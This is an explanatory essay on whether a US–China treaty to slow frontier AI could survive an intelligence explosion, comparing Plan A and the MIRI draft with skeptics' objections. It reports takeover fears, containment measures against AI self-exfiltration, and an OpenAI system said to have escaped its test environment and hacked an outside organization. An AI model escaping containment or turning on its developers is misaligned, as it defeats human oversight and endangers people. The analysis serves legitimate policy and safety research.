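# Whether a US–China AI treaty could hold during an intelligence explosion

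## What the treaty would do and what could break it

A US–China AI treaty, as researchers and some AI developers now discuss it, would commit both countries to pause or slow work on their most capable AI systems, where the United States leads China by some months. Supporters want the extra time for safety research because they expect AI to speed up its own development and fear that people could lose control of the result. That speed-up would also strain the treaty, since a country that kept working in secret might gain a great deal in a few months.

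Rivals have made agreements like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited strategic arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of an AI pause, the economist Li Gan points out that these agreements relied on terms the parties could check. He adds that two leading AI powers would have some advantages, because they have a large common stake and few parties are involved.

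### How an intelligence explosion would work

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does so much of AI research that each advance speeds up the next. At an ordinary AI lab, researchers think up a change to the way they train models, write the code, run an experiment on the lab's chips, and keep the change if it works. Enough of these changes produce a better model. If that model can write the code and run the experiments itself, the lab tries more ideas each week and reaches the next model sooner. The next model then takes over still more of the work, perhaps including the choice of which ideas to try. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, defines in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

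The loop may not accelerate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. If one link is weak enough, each round adds less than the last and the process dies out. He is least sure of the second link, because experiments need chips as well as researchers, and additional AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips. Recent evidence persuaded him that chips are not yet a bottleneck, but they could become one, and he considers an explosion far from inevitable.

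A subtler objection is that some training methods pay off only at very large scale, so a lab that could not add chips would find fewer of them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks it would slow progress only a little. His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their own progress.

Gan puts the loop into an equation. In words, and with the values he picks for his main example, it comes to this:

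speed of progress = research productivity of current models × √(compute spent on research)

Compute here means chips, data centers and electricity. Because speed depends on the square root of compute, four times the compute only doubles the speed. In the example, the first term rises tenfold between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, getting from one to the other takes 18 months. The first half takes about 15 months and the second half roughly three. The 18-month figure is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. But the lopsided timing matters a good deal for a treaty, and it follows from any loop in which better models make research much faster.

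### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research that AI performs, its oversight of AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

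Anthropic's June essay shows more clearly which parts of the job machines now do. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a standing test, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. The best model of May 2025 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and the best of April 2026 about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is worse at choosing the next step in research than at carrying it out. Anthropic went back to 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude for a next step. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Faster coding has also made human review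 a bottleneck.

An outside check followed in November from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the speedup, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and a figure of 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot narrow the estimate much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment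 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The cause is also disputed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later.

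The other striking evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

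That looks like a feedback loop closing, but there are other possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. The post expresses doubt about this but concedes that the test set is small.

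Data from both companies show that progress has sped up, but it is less certain whether AI caused most of the speedup. This matters for a treaty because a one-time jump leaves time to negotiate, while a feedback loop in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development may not. Governments may have to act without knowing which they face. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

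### Four kinds of agreement

"An AI treaty" can mean different things. The mildest version is an exchange of information. Each government might tell the other how much of its AI research is now done by AI, or how its labs allocate their chips. This could reduce guesswork and would be easy to keep, but a country could comply fully while still developing AI as fast as it can.

A treaty could permit some AI training and forbid the rest by capping the computation used in any single training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could verify such a cap. They would first locate the chips, then exclude facilities too small to matter, then check that the remaining data centers were running nothing above the cap. Computation is a proxy for danger, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. As training methods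 improve, labs can build stronger models with the same computation, so a fixed cap becomes more permissive each year.

Under a full halt, both countries stop advancing the frontier but may keep using their existing models and continue safety research. In Gan's summary of Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Anthropic's essay, a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

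A jointly paced slowdown lets the frontier advance in steps. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a version for companies suggested by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Labs would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Two governments could write the same rule into a treaty, but they would need a better measure than loss alone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A country could therefore respect a limit on loss and still build much stronger systems.

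### When each side would keep its word

An agreement is stable if each party prefers to keep it for as long as it is in force, given what it can see of the other. Two governments may both like the bargain when they sign it, but one may like it much less two years later, when faster chips have made a secret project more rewarding. Stability also depends on what each government can see, because one that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has to act on a guess.

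Suppose each government can either restrain itself or race. Each then faces four possible outcomes: both countries restrain themselves, both race, it breaks out (returns to forbidden development, openly or in secret) while its rival keeps the deal, or its rival breaks out while it keeps the deal. Whether the treaty holds depends on how each government ranks these outcomes, and two rankings matter most.

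| Rank | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Break out alone | Both restrain |
| Second | Both restrain | Break out alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Left waiting | Left waiting |

In a prisoners' dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It prefers racing ahead to shared restraint if the rival holds back, and prefers racing to holding back alone if the rival races. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer shared restraint. Promises do not help, since each side would want to break its own.

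If the top two rows are swapped, so that each government prefers shared restraint to winning alone, the situation becomes an assurance game. Each government then wants to restrain itself if it expects the other to do so, and to race if it expects the other to race. Either pattern can last, and which one the two countries get depends on trust. A government needs more trust to choose restraint when holding back while the other races would do it more harm, and less when it more strongly prefers shared restraint to winning alone.

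Washington's and Beijing's incentives would depend largely on what their leaders believe about the technology. A leader who thinks a rushed project would probably escape human control has little reason to want to win alone, while one who expects to control the technology and dominate with it has strong reason to. The two governments can hold different beliefs, and an election or a frightening accident can change them.

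Inspection can also reduce the incentive to cheat. In Gan's model, shared restraint leaves both countries better off, since it lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development while neither gains on the other, yet each still has an incentive to advance in secret. If inspectors would probably catch a breakout early, and the rival would then restart its own program, cheating would lead to a race that the cheater likes less than the deal. With good enough inspection, a prisoners' dilemma therefore comes to resemble an assurance game, in which each country prefers to cooperate if the other does. Racing remains an equilibrium in the model, so if both countries are already racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

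### Cheating, fear and speed

An agreement could fail in the obvious way, with one party cheating because it expects to gain. Anthropic's essay calls the incentive to defect secretly "enormous", because a party that continues while others pause could take the lead, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

An agreement can also fail without either side setting out to cheat. A government that would gladly keep the deal may come to fear that its rival is about to break it, and act first by restarting its own program or attacking the rival's. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributor Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, because the fear that a rival was close to a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if AI could never deliver one. Threats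 of swift punishment discourage cheating for gain, but they may alarm a government that is already nervous.

Faster AI progress makes cheating more tempting because each month of secret work achieves more. In Gan's example, three months of secret work cover a small part of the distance at the start and half of it at the end. Countries also keep building data centers during a pause, so the later a violator starts, the less time it needs to reach the capability level where the pause began. This shortens the response window, the time other countries have to detect a breakout and respond before it is too late.

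Faster AI progress would also make both sides more fearful. If satellites spotted an unexplained power line running to an industrial site in China or the US, a rival government with a year to respond could ask questions and send inspectors. With only weeks, it might have to decide what to do before it got answers, knowing that the other side would be under the same pressure.

Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues that a faster and more transparent race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) could steady relations between states. She sees the main danger in the long, murky period before it arrives, when states misjudge one another. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed itself is destabilizing because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and countries racing for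 a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress. It also concerns a race with no treaty in place, so it offers little help to two governments trying to keep one.

People take four positions on these problems. Some hold that inspections and prompt responses can keep a slowdown stable. Others expect any such agreement to break, or to reward whichever side cheats. Some strategists would skip the treaty and rely on threats to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. A fourth group would have the two governments start with small steps and see how far they lead.

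## The case that a verified slowdown can hold

Supporters of a verified slowdown think it could hold even if Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, because both governments have reason to fear an unchecked race and inspectors can keep track of the chips a race would need. Two groups have proposed detailed plans. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let AI improve slowly under inspection, with a long pause before superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, would halt AI development much earlier, perhaps for decades.

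### A danger to the winner as well

Both proposals assume that the country that wins the race could lose control of the AI it has built. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, contrasts this with nuclear weapons. Those are very unlikely to go off in their owner's hands, but he thinks it more likely than not that advanced AIs built under current conditions would turn on the people who made them. A president also could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home. Superintelligence might make that possible, so citizens of the leading country have their own reason to want limits. In the MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone, and that even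 a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act.

A simple comparison shows how much this argument can do. Suppose a government expects its rival to keep the deal and is deciding whether to race alone. Let p be the chance that its own project ends in catastrophe, L the loss from a catastrophe, and g the gain from winning safely, with both measured against shared restraint. The government does better to keep the deal when

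p × L > (1 − p) × g

If racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, it is a bad bet only when catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Few leaders would dispute that extinction is that bad. At a 1 percent risk the ratio rises to 99, and a leader who pictures a damaging accident far short of extinction may choose to race.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the Plan A scenario and its supplements, reports that Plan A's authors put p, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a full-speed race, at anywhere from 10 to 55 percent. Any figure in that range favors restraint unless a safe win would be nearly as good as a catastrophe would be bad. The US and Chinese governments were far less pessimistic in mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough to halt.

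China has a further motive because it is behind. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie would be better for China than a race it is losing. Kokotajlo cites the Second World War as a precedent for cooperation without trust, since American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

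### Plan A's timetable

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the US government takes the group's advice. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lead author Thomas Larsen wants the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The deal begins in 2029 with a count of chips. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, declare what they own. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than about 2,800, worth roughly $18 million. All new training stops in the meantime. Companies may still run their existing models for customers, and each country installs devices in the other's data centers to check that nobody is training a new one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare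 in August 2026 that one way to do this is to limit the bandwidth between chips, which makes a data center very inefficient for training but still able to answer users' questions.

Development resumes in 2030 in data centers that auditors from both countries can inspect. Each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and can check how the other is regulating, partly because nearly all frontier research is public. Alexander describes a ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models below that ceiling.

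In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035, and the limit on its capabilities stops rising. The scenario sets the limit there because such AIs could do a vast amount of research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, while guards could still contain them if they proved untrustworthy. Their data centers would have connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies would watch for suspicious behavior. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Regulators begin to loosen the limits in 2040, but the terms would let the pause continue until alignment was solved.

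*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that the two countries should let AI advance before 2035 because safety depends less on the length of a slowdown than on what researchers do with it. Researchers learn more by studying AIs close to the dangerous kind, and more capable AIs can do more of the research. Two countries with a deal can also use safer methods that need more computing power. For example, many current models reason in written words that people can read, but developers may soon find it more efficient to let them reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The countries could ban the unreadable method and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips.

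One co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent under a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50 percent under a crude ten-year cap on compute, and 20 percent with no slowdown. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, another co-author, puts the chance under Plan A at only 42 percent. Lifland's figure covers poor implementations as well as good ones, which partly explains the gap. All of these figures are guesses, as the authors acknowledge.

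A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it covers inspection and punishment thoroughly but gives almost no detail on how the two governments would make decisions together. The co-author partly answers this by arguing that regulators who can see each other's rules can negotiate until the rules match. That would help, but it doesn't settle what happens when Washington thinks the ceiling is safe to raise and Beijing does not. Under this plan, they would have to decide whether to raise the ceiling many times over several years.

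### Computers within the rival's reach

Plan A allows an enormous build-up of chips while the deal lasts. It favors progress from bigger computers over progress from better methods, because guards can watch a data center, but nobody can take back a method once it leaks. If the deal collapsed, however, both countries would race with far more compute than they had when they signed it.

Plan A's remedy is to make the new data centers easy to destroy. Each government would hold a kill switch for the other's machines. In case someone tampers with the switches, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them. If relations broke down, Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare, each country would wreck its own machines to keep the other from capturing them. A government that broke the deal to exploit the new compute would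 therefore lose it. Both countries would fall back on smaller reserves in "cold storage", which would roughly preserve the balance between them before the deal. Sites farther from the rival would be worse, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, because the two armies might fight over them or leave them standing as too hard to attack.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates from Plan A's figures that world compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He also cites its estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the speedup from ten times the compute is lower, about threefold, which is close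 to what Gan's square-root rule implies. At that rate, the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

Both calculations extrapolate from a guess far beyond anything measured. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also points out that a week-long experiment still takes a week, however many chips are available. Even so, the response window would be much shorter than it was at signing.

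If the United States cheats, China has to notice within days and destroy the American machines before their owners copy the best models elsewhere or fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centers. He worries most about whether China would carry out the attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Under the treaty, that fear would protect the cheater, since China would lose its own data centers in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the physical economy, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

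On Davidson's figures, China also seems to have less reason than the United States to carry out the threat. In the plan's version of 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent, but China has only 8 percent of the compute in cold storage and the United States has 80 percent. Destroying all compute outside cold storage would therefore reduce China's total from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

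Placing the data centers near the rival partly addresses the doubt that anyone would destroy them. If Chinese troops entered Mongolia, the Americans would have their own reason to destroy the data centers there, but someone in Beijing would still have to send the troops. Davidson raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would be an odd choice for governments that signed a treaty because they feared losing control of AI. Kokotajlo says the plan could go ahead without this fail-safe, but at greater risk. That risk is considerable, since his co-author concedes that the extra compute could leave the world in more danger than if it had never slowed down.

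Davidson, who is sympathetic to Plan A as a whole, proposes instead to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. Hidden programs could pick up those methods more easily, and the resulting systems might be harder to make safe. But governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas destroying chips they had already built would be very hard. That is a good reason to begin with Davidson's version, which would also leave a longer response window.

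### An earlier and longer halt

The MIRI draft, from November 2025, would freeze AI at a much lower level. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The main limit would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as many operations.

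Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take roughly two to five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, estimated from the chip's speed. The coalition would have to find existing chips and track new ones, and at first inspectors would need continuing physical access to them. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

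The draft would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They think a limit on training would fail without such a ban. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a lab could do with 10²⁴ operations what took about 240 times as many at the start, and eventually people could build dangerous AI on home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

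The treaty would ban research toward more capable general AI and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

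Proponents of a verified slowdown want it to start early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which is much more intrusive. A model that could do AI research might also find methods efficient enough to defeat the limits on hardware. Inspectors will also have more chips to find the longer governments wait.

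The halt would be long because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments can always end a long halt sooner than planned. Five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had demonstrated years of success, among other conditions. They distrust Plan A's central approach, in which AIs do much of the safety research, because the first AIs able to help may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

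The draft's supporters acknowledge that it has drawbacks. A government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a race would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. The draft also leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that openly broke the deal could move quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep both so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and the will to enforce the deal to prevent a breakout.

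Timing has become a more serious problem since the draft treaty was written. Its drafters wanted to stop AI before it could automate AI research, and they judged their terms technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once. Claude already does part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably have to control how laboratories use the models they already have, which would require the kind of intrusive inspection the draft tries to avoid.

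### What a hidden program could gain

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What stays allowed | Existing models, and slow development up to top-expert level | Existing models, small training runs and specialized AI |
| What inspectors watch | Chip production, declared data centers and frontier training | Chip production, AI chips, medium-sized training runs and researchers |
| Methods open to a hidden program | Most of the latest research, because it is public | What it already knows, steals or discovers |
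| What it has to overtake | A legal frontier that rises until 2035 | A frontier that stays where it was at signing |

Under Plan A, a covert project could read most of the newest research, but the legal projects would have vastly more chips and would also be improving. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the legal projects, or comes close enough to force them to respond, at around 20 percent. Under the MIRI draft, a covert project would have fewer new ideas to borrow, but if it succeeded it would pull ahead of everyone, because nobody else would be advancing. Cheating would therefore probably be slower than under Plan A, but more rewarding if it worked.

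A covert team might also find a design that needs far fewer chips. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that such leaps have been rare at levels of compute well below the frontier. Keeping research secret would not fully protect a treaty from such a leap. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposed limiting advanced research to scientists with security clearances, with Chinese officials stationed in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if those labs found a very efficient route to superintelligence. Both governments would then know about it, and each could use it secretly.

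The designs also differ in how long they can safely wait. Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going slowly is that the deal falls apart first. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the two governments let the last one expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A predicts that a complete halt would collapse into another race within about a decade, with less alignment research done than under its own proposal. It is still sympathetic to a halt and says it might turn out better, partly because inexpert regulators are less likely to get simple rules wrong.

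Their worry applies to Plan A as well. One of the authors estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years, and Plan A takes eleven years to get from the deal to the restart. Verification does improve during the scenario. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which agreements become more stable once lie detectors work well, because a cheater would need an excuse for refusing the test. But in the scenario, lie detectors don't work well until 2037.

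### Whether governments would adopt it

The people who wrote Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it. Hamamoto reports that they put the chance at 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked an outside organization in July 2026. His Lawfare interviewer noted that he also lowered his estimate of the chance that the United States simply races ahead, from 30 to 20 percent.

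Kokotajlo also now half regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until Washington and Beijing reach a deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. It could, for example, require them to use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, or let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. AI Futures Project expects such rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If it is right, moving first would reduce the US lead by less than a comparison of the two countries' labs would suggest.

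Washington may still refuse the final bargain. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts Beijing by offering American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The chip reserves in cold storage reduce Washington's risk a little, since they would restore the old balance of chips if the deal failed, but China would keep everything it had learned. The MIRI draft would not require companies to publish their research, yet Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under that draft too.

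## The case that an agreement would break or favor the cheater

Skeptics think an AI treaty would hold back the United States while China kept developing AI, or would collapse once one side saw a chance to win. Some follow the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals with opposed political aims cannot agree on limits that matter. Others, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, share many of treaty supporters' fears about AI but doubt that Beijing would join or that a deal would last.

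### Unequal compliance

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the case most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that a treaty would constrain the US more than China. American companies would mostly obey it because US law would require them to. In China, politics takes precedence over law, so the Communist Party could sign the treaty and then make sure Chinese labs ignored it.

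They also argue that a pause favors whoever is behind. China trails in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. A cheater would also gain knowledge. They say past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a country that broke the rules kept learning.

An American lab can comply quickly with a government order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release, according to the journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's article. Beijing can also give orders to its companies, but the skeptics worry that it would not want to.

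The best reply is that a verified treaty does not rely on Chinese courts. If inspectors can see what Chinese data centers are doing, it matters much less whether Chinese officials respect the law. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of bad faith is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns evasion of American export rules, which Beijing never agreed to. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases do show that chips get past export controls, but that is as much a problem for Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy of denying China the chips.

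Scott Alexander points out that being behind also gives China a reason to want the deal, although that reason would weaken if a covert project let it catch up. Beijing also seems less eager for a treaty than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found official pushback, and skepticism among Chinese technology and policy experts similar to that in the United States.

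A broader form of the argument, made in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025), is that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in the stability that Washington hopes to get from arms control. But countries can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that successful agreements served several purposes at once. For example, American supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. China could likewise prefer a pause to a race without sharing America's aims.

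The argument is still right that the United States is more open than China. A secret Chinese project could stay hidden longer than an American one, which journalists or employees might expose. Detecting such projects would therefore depend more on inspectors in China, where the government has more that it wants to hide.

### Counting something that is not a weapon

Arms inspectors traditionally count objects such as missiles and ships. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI the same way. Within a single day, the same model might help a lawyer with a brief, a scammer with phishing emails and a biologist with a new protein, and an inspector would find nothing changed in the inventory. Countries compete over chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors cannot cap any of these. (They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part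 of the article that contains this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.)

They fear that an AI agreement would spread the capability it was supposed to control, as Atoms for Peace did. President Eisenhower proposed that program in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international oversight, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programs.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more careful version of this argument. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they point out that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so that alone cannot explain why some technologies are hard to control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they blame a combination of two features, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Military AI looks much like civilian AI, so inspectors have to look closely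 to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals a great deal about both. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, whereas AI inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what armies do with AI. It has less force against a pause, which would stop large training runs for both military and civilian use. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes a similar choice between the world wars. Governments could not agree to limit military vehicles, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them. They could have banned all motor vehicles, and spies might have been able to check compliance, but the ban would have badly hurt the civilian economy. A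 full halt to frontier AI has the same tradeoff. It is easier to check because it forbids more, but both countries lose whatever good the forbidden models would have done.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States and its allies to control chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". A government that could trace chips well enough to keep them from China could do much of the counting that a treaty would require. It would still have to find out what the chips were doing, which is harder.

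Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading countries and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Rockets became easier to distinguish in a similar way. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space launchers stood above ground. A cartel might make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about an intelligence explosion, because the dangerous work there is research that a civilian company can do.

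### What else inspectors would see

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually be better off agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare, they argue, because a country could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

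Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other country detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the cheater than getting caught. S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that one can offer the other for complying. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the country keeps the deal when

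[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret project has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, it must be able to detect about 88 percent of them. An intelligence explosion would raise the requirement in the same way, because a covert project could achieve more before anyone found it.

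There is also a limit to how open a country can safely be. At some point inspections reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather use the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that point comes when inspections can detect 60 percent of attempts, a deal in the example is possible at the slower pace but not at the faster one. On this account, few arms agreements exist because one side often needs more openness than the other can safely give.

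A government that obstructs inspectors may be hiding something other than a violation, and misreading its motives can be disastrous, as it was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to check that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed visits to his palaces and to the security office that both hid the programs and protected him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

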